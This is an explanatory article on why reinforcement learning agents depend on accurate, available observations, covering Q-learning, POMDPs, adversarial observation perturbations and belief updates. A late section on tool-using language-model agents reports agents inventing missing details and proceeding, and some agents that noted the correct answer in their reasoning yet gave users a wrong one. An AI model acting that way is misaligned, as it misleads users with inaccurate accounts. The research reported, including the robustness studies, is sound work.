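# Why reinforcement learning agents depend on accurate and available observations

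## States, observations and the two ways an agent uses them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from their consequences. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots, network controllers and drones. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment (everything outside the agent) changes in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Its task is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over the long run.

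The state is everything about the environment that matters for predicting what happens next, given the agent's action. In chess, that is little more than the position on the board and whose turn it is. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses a more complicated example throughout, in which drones serve as flying base stations for mobile users. The state there includes the locations of the drones and users, the traffic the users generate and the charge left in each battery.

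The drones also show why an agent should not simply grab the next reward. A drone that hovers over a dense crowd earns a lot at that moment, but with a nearly empty battery it will soon drop out of service, and flying off to recharge would earn more in total. So the agent maximises the discounted return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the shorter route is worth slightly more.

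A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action. A value function gives the expected total future reward under a policy, discounted as above. V(s) gives this value starting from a state s, while Q(s, a) gives it starting from a state s and a first action a. Q is more convenient for making decisions because the agent can simply choose the available action with the highest value.

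A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each such step, and a discount factor. The model dates back to operations research in the 1950s. If all its quantities are known, one can compute the best policy without trial and error. Reinforcement learning is used when the probabilities and rewards are unknown and the agent can learn only from its own experience.

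### One learning update in numbers

Q-learning is among the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. In its simplest form it keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Say the agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The algorithm then changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The expression r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the target. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action at s′, according to the current table. The term in square brackets is the gap between the target and the old entry, and the learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. Updating one estimate with another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn before a task ends, but an error in one entry can spread to others.

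Murphy works the update through on a corridor of three squares, with S1 at the top, S2 in the middle and S3 at the bottom. The agent can move up or down. Leaving at the bottom earns 1 and ends the episode, leaving at the top ends it with nothing, and every other step earns 0. Take γ = 0.9, η = 1 and a table full of zeros. In the first episode the agent wanders about and eventually steps down out of S3, so Q(S3, down) becomes 1. In the second it steps down from S2 to S3. The reward for that step is 0, and the best entry at S3 is now 1:

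Q(S2, down) ← 0 + 1 × [ 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 ] = 0.9

(With η = 0.5, the new entry would have been 0.45.) In the third episode, a similar step from S1 gives Q(S1, down) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After three episodes, an agent that picks the largest entry will walk down from any square.

### The Markov property

A state signal has the Markov property when, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to predictions of the future:

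P(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | S₀, A₀, …, Sₜ, Aₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁, Rₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a grid in which an agent on square A moves to B, C or D with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, whatever route it took to A. This has a large practical benefit. According to *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020), the best policy that uses only a Markov state does as well as the best policy that uses the complete history, so the agent does not need to remember that history.

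Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Each time the agent takes an action in a state, the algorithm updates the entry for that pair, regardless of how the agent reached the state. This works if the Markov property holds, because the reward and next state then come from the same distribution every time the agent takes that action in that state.

Suppose, though, that a cheaper sensor in the corridor shows "top" in S1 and "lower part" in both S2 and S3. An agent that has just come down from the top is in S2, and one more step down will earn 0. An agent that has come down two squares is in S3, and one more step will earn 1. Knowing the past now improves the prediction a good deal, so "lower part" is not a Markov state. The table still has only one entry for stepping down there, and with η = 1 that entry never settles. On each walk down the corridor, the step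 out of S2 sets it to 0.9 and the step out of S3 sets it back to 1, because "lower part" has no single value. The mix-up does no harm here, since down is the right move in both squares, but the agent's calculations would have looked the same to it if the two squares had required different moves.

*Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) describes what happens in general when Q-learning runs on a signal that lacks the Markov property. Each update contains the term an MDP would give, plus an offset due entirely to the missing property.

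### State and observation

Real agents rarely read the state directly and rely on sensors instead. An observation is what the agent receives about the state at a given step, and it can be incomplete, inaccurate or both. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze may see only what is in front of it, and sensor noise can corrupt even that view.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this by adding to an MDP a set of possible observations and, for each state, the probability of each observation, P(o | s). In the corridor, a noisy position sensor in S2 might report "S2" with probability 0.8 and each neighbouring square with probability 0.1. The cheap sensor reports "lower part" with probability 1 in both S2 and S3. An MDP is the special case in which every state produces its own observation with certainty. The environment in a POMDP is still Markov, but the sequence of observations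 usually isn't, so the best policy may need the whole history or a belief, which is a probability for each state given that history.

Writers do not always distinguish "state" from "observation". Bista uses the symbol s for "a state or observation", and *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* uses "the state" for whatever information the agent has. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates the two terms and treats an observation identical to the state as a special case, the one an MDP assumes.

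*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* points out that all the same algorithms can be run on a partially observable problem by putting the observation where the state should be. The code runs without an error message. *SoK* (2026) gives some idea of how often people do this. It reviews 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, to cybersecurity. Twenty had clear problems with partial observability and another 20 had lesser ones. Eight of those 40 acknowledged the issue but did nothing to mitigate it. These figures probably overstate how common the problem is in other fields, since attackers conceal things on purpose, but the practice isn't specific to security.

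A Markov game, or stochastic game, extends the Markov decision process (MDP) to several agents, each with its own reward. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* describes it as a set of MDPs, one for each agent, linked by their reward functions and state transitions.

### Wrong, missing and insufficient observations

Integrity means that the agent receives the observation the sensor should have produced. A car's satellite navigation lacks integrity if its reading is two metres off and puts the car in the wrong lane. Availability means that the observation arrives in time to be used. Satellite navigation lacks availability if it stops working in a tunnel or announces an exit after the car has passed it.

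Partial observability is a separate problem in which an accurate, timely reading does not determine the state. For example, a correct latitude and longitude reading is the same on every floor of a multi-storey car park. Bista gives an example from robotics, where a camera image shows a robot's position but not its speed. Two identical images can correspond to different speeds, and the same action then leads to different next states. An agent that treats the single image as the state is, in Bista's words, "solving a different problem from the one we intended". A few recent images or an estimate of the speed would help, but repairing the camera would not.

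Integrity can fail by accident or through deliberate interference. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups both together as sensing that is flawed, inaccurate or maliciously perturbed. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) models small drones that must keep their distance from other traffic while their satellite positioning is degraded or an attacker feeds it false signals. In that model, these faults alter only the agent's observation, by a bounded amount, and the airspace behaves as normal. The reward depends on the true state, which is realistic because whether two drones collide depends on their actual positions.

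The distinction between bad integrity and partial observability is less clear in mathematics than in engineering. If a sensor errs at random with known, constant probabilities, a designer can include the errors in P(o | s) and treat the whole problem as a POMDP. The model can also include a lost reading as an extra observation that means "nothing arrived". A fault is a departure from the observation probabilities that the designers built the agent for, or that it learned under. An attacker who picks each error to do the most harm need not follow any fixed probabilities.

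### The argument in four premises

The argument that reinforcement learning agents depend on accurate and available observations has four premises. It starts from the fact that an agent uses observations both to act and to learn.

1. The policy chooses from observations, so errors in them reach actions. The true state is not among the policy's inputs. A drone with a false position steers by the false position, and if no position arrives it has to act on an old one or on none.

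2. The agent computes its learning updates from observations, so errors in them reach the policy itself. Take the corridor again, in the second episode, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The agent steps down from S2 to S3, but the sensor reads S1, where all entries are still 0. The target is then 0 instead of 0.9, and the agent learns nothing from a useful step. Or the agent steps out of S3 and earns 1 while the sensor has its starting square as S1. Now Q(S1, down) becomes 1, when the correct value is 0.81. If the reading is missing, the agent cannot tell which entry to change. A wrong entry stays in the table after the sensor recovers, until later visits correct it. The reward can go wrong as well: in Murphy's general picture the agent works out its own reward by comparing its internal state, which it builds from observations, with its goal.

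3. Convergence guarantees assume that the observation serves as a Markov state. A convergence guarantee is a proof that the learned values approach the correct ones as experience accumulates, under certain conditions on exploration and learning rates. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that such proofs, for the family of algorithms that includes Q-learning, generally require a Markovian environment, while most real problems are not Markovian. Proofs do exist for some non-Markovian environments, among them the one in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023), though the limit they establish need not be the correct value of anything.

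4. Other learning agents break that assumption even when sensors are perfect. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an MDP has room for other agents only as part of the environment, which makes them "fixed in their behavior". Agents that learn are not fixed. As their policies change, the same action in the same state starts to lead somewhere else. A drone may know the position of every other drone to the centimetre and still have no reading of how their policies will have changed by next week.

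## How a false observation leads a trained policy to a bad action

The simplest test of the first premise, that errors in observations affect the agent's actions, uses a policy that has finished training. Researchers falsify only what the agent observes and leave the environment unchanged, so any reward the agent loses is due to worse actions.

### The state-adversarial model

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) introduced the standard model of this situation, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary MDP with a function ν (nu) that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), and a set B(s) of the replacements allowed in state s. If a position sensor is never more than two metres off, B(s) contains every position within two metres of the true one.

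At each step the agent acts on the observation ν(s), but the next state and the reward depend on the true state s, as in the model of drones with degraded satellite positioning. Zhang and colleagues call whatever chooses ν an adversary. The adversary can be an attacker, but the same mathematics also covers the worst case of an ordinary sensor error. The theory assumes that ν does not change over time, so a given state always produces the same false reading.

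For a fixed policy π and a fixed ν, the value of starting in state s is:

Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′) ]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each next state and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. Only the policy uses the false state, and everything else uses the true state. Doing in state s what π would do in ν(s) is itself a policy, so the usual methods can compute its value. They can also compute the worst case for a fixed policy by choosing, in each state, the false reading from B(s) that gives the lowest value, and repeating until the values converge, which Zhang and colleagues prove they do.

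The state-adversarial model differs from a robust Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the true state but the dynamics or rewards may differ from those it expects. A robot whose leg is heavier than in simulation fits the robust MDP, while a robot that misreads the angle of its leg fits the state-adversarial model. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) treat both as a search for the policy with the best worst case, taken over transition probabilities and rewards in a robust MDP and over observed states in the state-adversarial model. If the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the rest, a robust MDP has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in the same state. The state-adversarial model is not guaranteed to have a deterministic best policy.

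A POMDP has fixed probabilities for observation errors, but in the state-adversarial model the worst adversary ν depends on the policy, so changing the policy may change the worst case. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that if ν stays fixed while the agent adapts, the agent faces a POMDP, and memory can help it.

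### Why there may be no best policy

The 2020 paper proves its main negative results with an example of three states, S1, S2 and S3, arranged in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns 1 for moving from S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's printed list of transitions contains slips, but this version reproduces the paper's values.) With true observations and γ = 0.99, the best policy is to move from S1 and stay in S2 or S3. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

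Now let any state look like any other. When the agent is in S1, show it S2. It stays, earns nothing and is still in S1:

Ṽ(S1) = 0 + 0.99 × Ṽ(S1)

The only solution is Ṽ(S1) = 0. When the agent is in S2 or S3, show it S1, and it moves on for no reward. A policy that was perfect is now worth nothing from any starting point. Other policies do better:

| Policy | Worst-case value from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
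|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for true observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin each time | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin-tossing policy ignores its observations, so falsifying them changes nothing. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any random one. When observations are falsified in this example, none of the eight deterministic policies does as well as the coin-tossing policy in all three states. Six of them react to the observation, and their value falls to 0 in every state. The other two are in the table.

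No policy of any kind is best in every state either. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, the agent must stay whenever it sees S2 or S3. Since S2 can look like S1, it must also stay when it sees S1. But then it never leaves S1 and earns nothing there, while the coin-flip policy earns 50. A designer can still rank policies by their average over starting states, but the ranking depends on how likely each starting state is.

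This example is harsh because a false reading can make any state look like one that needs the opposite action. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) rules out such cases by assuming that the true state and the false one always have the same best action. Under that assumption, a best robust policy exists, is deterministic, and is the same as the best policy for true observations. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the approach to algorithms that learn a policy directly. These results don't contradict the 2020 theorems, because they depend on an assumption that may not hold in a given application. Altering a few pixels in a video game does not change where the ball is, and a person looking at the screen would play the same move. But a position error the width of a traffic lane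 can make the wrong action look best.

### How much the agent can lose

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage. For any policy, the largest loss of value in any state is at most C × D, where

C = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × (largest absolute reward)

and D measures how far an allowed false observation can shift the policy's action probabilities. Technically D is the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), for any state s and any false state ŝ in B(s). It is 0 if the probabilities never change and 1 if the agent can switch with certainty to a different action. The limit therefore depends on how much the agent's behaviour changes, and the size of the sensor error matters only through that.

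With γ = 0.99, the fraction γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so C is 2 × 9,901 = 19,802 times the largest reward. But the return always lies between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so the loss cannot exceed 200 times that reward. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 1%. It is more useful with γ = 0.9, where C is 182 times the largest reward, the loss cannot exceed 20 times that reward, and the threshold for D rises to about 11%.

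It would be natural to blame a loose proof, but small shifts in behaviour really can be this expensive. Take a machine that earns 1 for each step it keeps running. If it ever stops, it loses 1 at that step and at every later one. With true observations the agent never stops it, and the value is 100. Suppose false observations make the agent stop it with probability 0.01 at each step. Then

Ṽ = 0.99 × (1 + 0.99 Ṽ) + 0.01 × (−100)

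which gives a value of about −0.5. A 1% shift has cost about 100, roughly half of the 198 that the theorem allows. A guarantee that has to cover every environment cannot be much more reassuring than this one.

An agent trained by Q-learning picks a single action, so D is either 0 or 1. The loss is zero if no allowed falsification changes any action, but if even one does, the theorem gives no useful limit on the loss. The theorem is more helpful for training, because it suggests penalising a policy for changing its actions when the observation changes slightly.

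### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots, Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and Humanoid. They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. They shifted every sensor reading slightly, by at most 0.075 on a normalised scale for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d. The errors were either random or the most damaging that several search methods could find within the same limit. The table gives average reward over 50 episodes.

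| Training | Observations at test time | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Ordinary | Random error | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Ordinary | Worst error found | 734 | 914 | 884 |
| With the penalty | True | 3,523 | 4,912 | 6,624 |
| With the penalty | Worst error found | 1,403 | 2,468 | 6,074 |
| Half of steps falsified | True | 174 | −11 | 234 |
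| Half of steps falsified | Worst error found | 42 | −12 | 98 |

In Hopper, random error reduced the reward by 8%, while the worst error of the same size reduced it by 77%. In Humanoid, random error did no measurable harm, probably because an observation consists of 376 numbers and a random shift in all of them seldom points in a direction that affects performance. A robustness test with random noise is a reasonable guide to how a policy will handle a noisy sensor, but it is of little use for predicting the effect of an attacker, or of a fault that happens to push observations in a harmful direction at every step.

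The penalty recovered part of the loss in Hopper and Walker2d, and most of it in Humanoid. It also raised Humanoid's reward with true observations, from 5,271 to 6,624. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents with the penalty and at least 15 without it, and report that this improvement was consistent. They suggest that a steadier policy helps in a task that is hard to learn. So protecting an agent against false observations need not lower its reward when the observations are true.

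The obvious alternative, training on falsified observations, worked badly. When the researchers falsified half of the training steps and left the algorithm unchanged, the Hopper agent earned a reward of 174 with true observations and the Walker2d agent earned a negative reward, because the false observations had affected what the agents learned as well as how they acted.

The results were starker in Atari games, where the agents played from the screen image using DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. The researchers changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. In Pong, the average score fell from +21, a perfect win, to −21, a total defeat. In Freeway, it fell from 34 to 0. With the penalty, the Pong agent scored 21 again, and the researchers could prove that no change of that size would have altered any of its actions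 during play, so D was 0. The Freeway agent scored 30 with or without falsification, so the protection lowered its score in normal play by four points. A Pong agent trained on falsified frames scored 10 on true frames and still lost 21–0 on false ones.

The worst error found depends on how good the search is, and a year later Zhang and colleagues introduced a better search method. A fixed agent is part of the adversary's environment, so choosing the worst false observations is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In two other simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the strongest earlier method had made the robot stall and collect less than a tenth of its usual reward. The learned adversary made it run backwards, for a large negative reward. This adversary also lowered the scores of agents trained with the penalty, so the 2020 scores for those agents under attack were somewhat optimistic.

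The same paper shows that neural networks are only part of the problem. It describes an agent that follows the best policy for a small grid, computed with a table and no network. A false reading of a single cell was enough to send that agent into a trap repeatedly, when it would otherwise have reached its goal. A more stable network would not help there, because the right action differs from one cell to the next.

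### What protects agents now

Protection against small pixel changes has improved much since 2020. By 2025 a defended Freeway agent could keep between 28 and 31 of its 34 points under the standard pixel-noise tests, some of which changed each pixel by up to 15/255. But Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that these defences look strong because the tests hardly ever change what the picture shows. They used a generative model to produce realistic false images with a different meaning, such as a driving simulator view in which the pedestrians at a crossing had disappeared.

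The defences failed in these tests. When every Pong frame was false, an agent with the 2020 penalty scored −21, and most agents with later defences scored within half a point of that. The best of them averaged −14. The Freeway agent that had kept about 29 points fell to 22 or 11, depending on the kind of false image. In the driving simulator, the average reward dropped from 40 to 21 at best. These tests assume an attacker who knows the true state and the agent's policy, so they don't predict how a dirty camera would affect an agent. They do show where the assumption that the best action stays the same fails. For example, if the pedestrian is missing from the picture, the best action for that picture is to drive on.

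An agent can guard against a false observation by keeping a list of the states it might be in and choosing the action whose worst outcome over that list is best. Suppose there are two possible states. In the first, going forward is worth 9 and waiting is worth 4. In the second, going forward is worth −10 and waiting is worth 3. An agent that trusts an observation of the first state goes forward, but the cautious agent compares the worst outcomes, −10 and 3, and waits. Making the policy less sensitive to changes in its observations would not solve the problem, because the agent still has to react when a pedestrian really does appear.

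Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested this rule on a small map with a prize, two bombs and a barrier. The agent moved half a unit at a time, and its reading could be off by a quarter of a unit in each direction. Over ten training runs, an ordinary agent averaged 4.08 with true readings, 4.34 with random errors and −20.75 with errors chosen against it. The cautious agent averaged 3.67, 4.37 and 1.98. Its protection depended on using earlier readings and actions to rule out states. A version that built its list from the current reading alone did worse than no defence (−26.02).

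Most of the benefit came from caution when choosing actions, and much less from how the agent had learned its values. This is inconvenient for designers, who would prefer to build in robustness once, during training. Caution can also do far more harm than good. On a coarser version of the map, where the reading could be a whole square off, an ordinary agent earned 7.35 with true readings and the cautious one averaged −687. The cautious agent usually had three or four possible locations to consider, and it avoided the bomb so strictly that about 70% of its episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit.

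Random error can also do harm. In the same study, ordinary agents scored a perfect 500 with true readings in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With random errors of up to 0.05 in each reading, they averaged 291, while the cautious agents averaged 484. There were only five agents of each kind and their scores varied widely, but balancing a pole leaves less room for error than Hopper's gait does.

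### Language-model agents with failing tools

A language model that works as an agent observes much of its world through tools. When it sends a search query or runs code, the result is its observation. Developers increasingly train such agents by reinforcement learning, so wrong and missing observations are a concern for these agents too.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, several of them trained by reinforcement learning to use tools. In one group of tests, the agent's first tool call returned an error message, such as a timeout, instead of a result, and the agent had one more turn to recover. The benchmark classes these failures as changes to the environment's transitions, but for the agent they amount to a missing observation, though the error message makes clear that it is missing. The agents trained by reinforcement learning lost between 20 and 40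 percentage points of accuracy. A model trained on worked examples lost 58 points, which left its accuracy at about 2%. Typos and rewordings, which the benchmark counts as observation errors, lowered accuracy by less than five points.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning itself helps. Three models trained with the ToolRL recipe solved 32–33% of tasks after a failed call, compared with 34–37% before that training. Models trained with another recipe, MUA-RL, which uses longer conversations with simulated users, did better than their untrained counterparts at two of three sizes. The training tasks seem to matter. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a ToolRL model on tasks with typos, decoy tools and misleading descriptions, a failed call lowered its score by 23.1 points instead of 31.5, although it had never encountered a failed call in training. It had become less likely to give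 up without trying again.

An agent that lacks information can respond badly by giving up or by inventing what is missing. *StateAlign* (2026) reports that agents often invent details and proceed when they should ask the user or look something up, sometimes after noting in their own reasoning that the information is missing. Some agents trained by reinforcement learning completed more tasks than the model they started from but also invented more details. The paper's method trains a model on situations that differ in how much information is available. In three sizes of model, this led to fewer invented details than training on the same data with rewards for task outcomes alone.

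Misleading search results can harm an agent's answers more than having no results. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the same question-answering agent correct search results, no results or misleading ones, and changed nothing else. They scored its answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answers. One mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8 with correct results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. It scored 39.1 when the early results were misleading but later ones were correct. The researchers prompted existing models without training them for the task, so this is evidence about tool-using agents in general.

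The same limit applies to *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), in which Yang, Song and colleagues planted plausible errors in the tool results of 14 recent models. The errors reached the final answer in 68% of cases with web search, 40% with a second language model that summarised documents, and 36% with a code executor. The models answered many of these questions correctly without a tool, but even on those, errors from web search reached the final answer 56% of the time. Some agents questioned the result in their reasoning, even stated the right answer, and then gave the user the wrong one. Instructions to verify tool results reduced the problem with all three tools, while the further training that the researchers tried helped only a little.

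## How an ambiguous observation becomes a wrong decision

Aliasing occurs when two different states produce the same observation, which can happen even when the sensor works perfectly. It becomes harmful when the two states need different actions. It did no harm in the corridor because down was the right move in both of the squares that looked alike.

### Two states that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two actions, A and B, and two states that produce the same observation. In state 1, B earns a reward of 1 and takes the agent to state 2, while A earns −1 and leaves it in state 1. In state 2, A earns 1 and takes the agent to state 1, while B earns −1 and leaves it in state 2.

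Take γ = 0.9. An agent that knew the state would earn 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A memoryless policy looks only at the current observation, and here there is only one observation to look at. If the policy is also deterministic, it must either always choose A or always choose B. Suppose the agent always chooses A and starts in state 2. It earns 1, moves to state 1, and then loses 1 at every step for ever:

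1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

That start is lucky, because the same policy earns −10 from state 1. An agent that chooses each action by coin toss is right half the time in either state, so it earns 0 on average.

| Policy | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right action in each state (full information) | 10 | 10 |
| Always A | −10 | −8 |
| Always B | −8 | −10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 0 | 0 |
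| Alternate, starting with A | 8 | 10 |

Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 multiplies every gap in the table by 1,000, so the reward an agent can lose by confusing two states has no upper limit. Singh and colleagues used this to argue that the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning cannot be expected to decline gradually as a problem moves away from the Markov property.

A coin toss also did well in the earlier example of three states in a ring, but there an adversary was falsifying the observations, whereas here every observation is correct. The deterministic agent does badly because its own action takes it to the state where that action is wrong and keeps it there. If each state were equally likely at every step, regardless of the agent's actions, always choosing A would also earn 0 on average, and the coin toss would have no advantage.

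### Do random policies help in practice?

A stochastic memoryless policy gives each action a probability based only on the current observation. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan) presents a method for finding good policies of this kind, and *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (Williams and Singh, 1998) tests a version of it. On the two-state problem, that version learned to choose A and B about equally often.

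Their most practical test was a queue. Jobs of three types arrived one at a time, and the agent assigned each to one of three servers, each of which was fastest at one type. The agent could observe the type of the waiting job but not how busy the servers were. The best deterministic policy sent each job to its specialist server and placed 87% of jobs, dropping the rest because the chosen server was full. The learned random policy placed 95%. Half of all jobs were of type 1, and the policy sent about a quarter of those to the server that specialised in the rarest type, which spread the load even though the agent could not observe the queues.

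A method with memory did better still in another test, a small grid where the agent could sense only the walls to its east and west and whether it had reached one of two special squares. The best deterministic memoryless policy earned a reward of 0.024 per step and the learned random one earned 0.047, while an earlier method that used memory had earned 0.12.

It is less clear how often randomness is worth using. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, doubt that the advantage is general, and prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety matter. They also cite a large benchmark in which memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible value on 60% of the problems. So an agent can often ignore its past with only a modest loss of value. However, finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently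 for every problem.

Which of these policies is best can also depend on where the agent starts. An MDP always has a policy that is best from every starting state, but Singh and colleagues showed that a problem with aliased states may have no such memoryless policy. Anderson and Montúfar (2026) find in *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs* that even the locally best policies, those that no small change improves, can depend on how likely each starting state is.

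### Belief

The last row of the table shows that the two-state problem requires little memory. Choosing A leaves the agent in state 1, whichever state it started in. From then on, the agent can tell which state it is in without the sensor by remembering only its last action.

A belief extends this idea to cases where the agent cannot be certain. Write b(s) for the probability it gives to state s, based on everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

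b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the probability, predicted before the observation comes in, that the agent has arrived in s′. Multiplying by P(o | s′) then gives more weight to the states in which that observation is likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) illustrates the belief update with a row of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, where square 2 is the goal. The agent can move left or right, stays put if it hits a wall, and can observe only whether it is at the goal. After each visit to the goal, it lands in one of the other squares at random, so its probabilities of being in squares 0 to 3 are (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3).

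The agent now moves right and does not see the goal. If it had been in square 1 before the move, it would have reached the goal. So it was either in square 0 and is now in square 1, or it was in square 3, hit the wall and stayed there. Each of these cases had probability 1/3, and the observation "not at the goal" had probability 2/3, so the new belief is (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). If the agent moves right again and still does not see the goal, it must be in square 3.

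The belief can replace the state because it has the Markov property. The current belief and action determine the probability of each next observation, and together with that observation they determine the next belief. They also determine the expected reward, which is the average of the rewards in each state, weighted by b(s). Earlier beliefs therefore add nothing to the prediction, and a POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. An optimal policy for this "belief MDP" is also optimal for the original problem, given what the agent can observe.

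The agent's reward in this new problem depends on what it believes. Cassandra and colleagues argue that the agent can't increase its reward by choosing optimistic beliefs, because Bayes' rule determines what it believes. This argument assumes that the agent has the right probabilities to put into the rule.

This approach requires a lot of computation. Even two states give infinitely many beliefs, since the probability of one state can be any number from 0 to 1. The largest problem that Cassandra and colleagues solved had 23 states. Later methods find approximate solutions to far larger problems, but exact planning for a fixed number of steps remains intractable in general.

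To act well, an agent must keep certain histories distinct in its memory, though it need not calculate probabilities. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a minimum loss for an agent whose memory merges them. Suppose an event has probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, the two histories are equally common, and the agent must bet on whether the event will happen. If its memory merges the histories, it must bet the same way after both or randomize with the same odds. Either way, it wins half its bets on average, while an agent that kept the histories distinct would win 90%. The loss is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44% of the achievable success rate, which is exactly the minimum in Nayebi's theorem. Aliasing can therefore also arise inside the agent, even when its sensors have supplied the information it needs.

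### What information is worth

The two-state problem also shows what a better observation is worth. Let b be the probability that the agent is in state 2. If it starts with A, it earns 1 with probability b and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2b − 1. After that it knows its state and earns 1 at every step, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the start. So starting with A is worth 8 + 2b. By the same reasoning, starting with B is worth 10 − 2b. The agent takes whichever is larger:

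V(b) = max(8 + 2b, 10 − 2b)

The graph of V(b) is V-shaped, with a minimum of 9 at b = 0.5 and a maximum of 10 at both ends, where the agent is certain.

The general case has the same structure. A fixed plan specifies what to do after each possible series of observations. The plan has some value in each state, and its value under a belief is the average of these values, weighted by the belief. Plotted against the belief, this average is a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two states). The agent picks the best plan for its belief, so its value at each belief is the height of the highest line there. The maximum of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, which means the value function is convex in the belief.

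A reading cannot lower the agent's expected value, because that value is a convex function of its belief. The average of the agent's possible beliefs after a reading, weighted by their probabilities, equals its present belief. For any convex function, the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. Suppose the agent starts at b = 0.5 and gets one reading from a sensor that is 90% accurate. Its belief moves to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The value rises from 9 to 9.8 in either case, so the reading is worth 0.8. A perfect reading would be worth 1.

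The value of a reading can be zero if the agent would choose the same action whatever the result. For example, if b is already 0.9 and the sensor is only 60% accurate, the reading moves the belief to about 0.93 or 0.86, and the agent starts with A in both cases.

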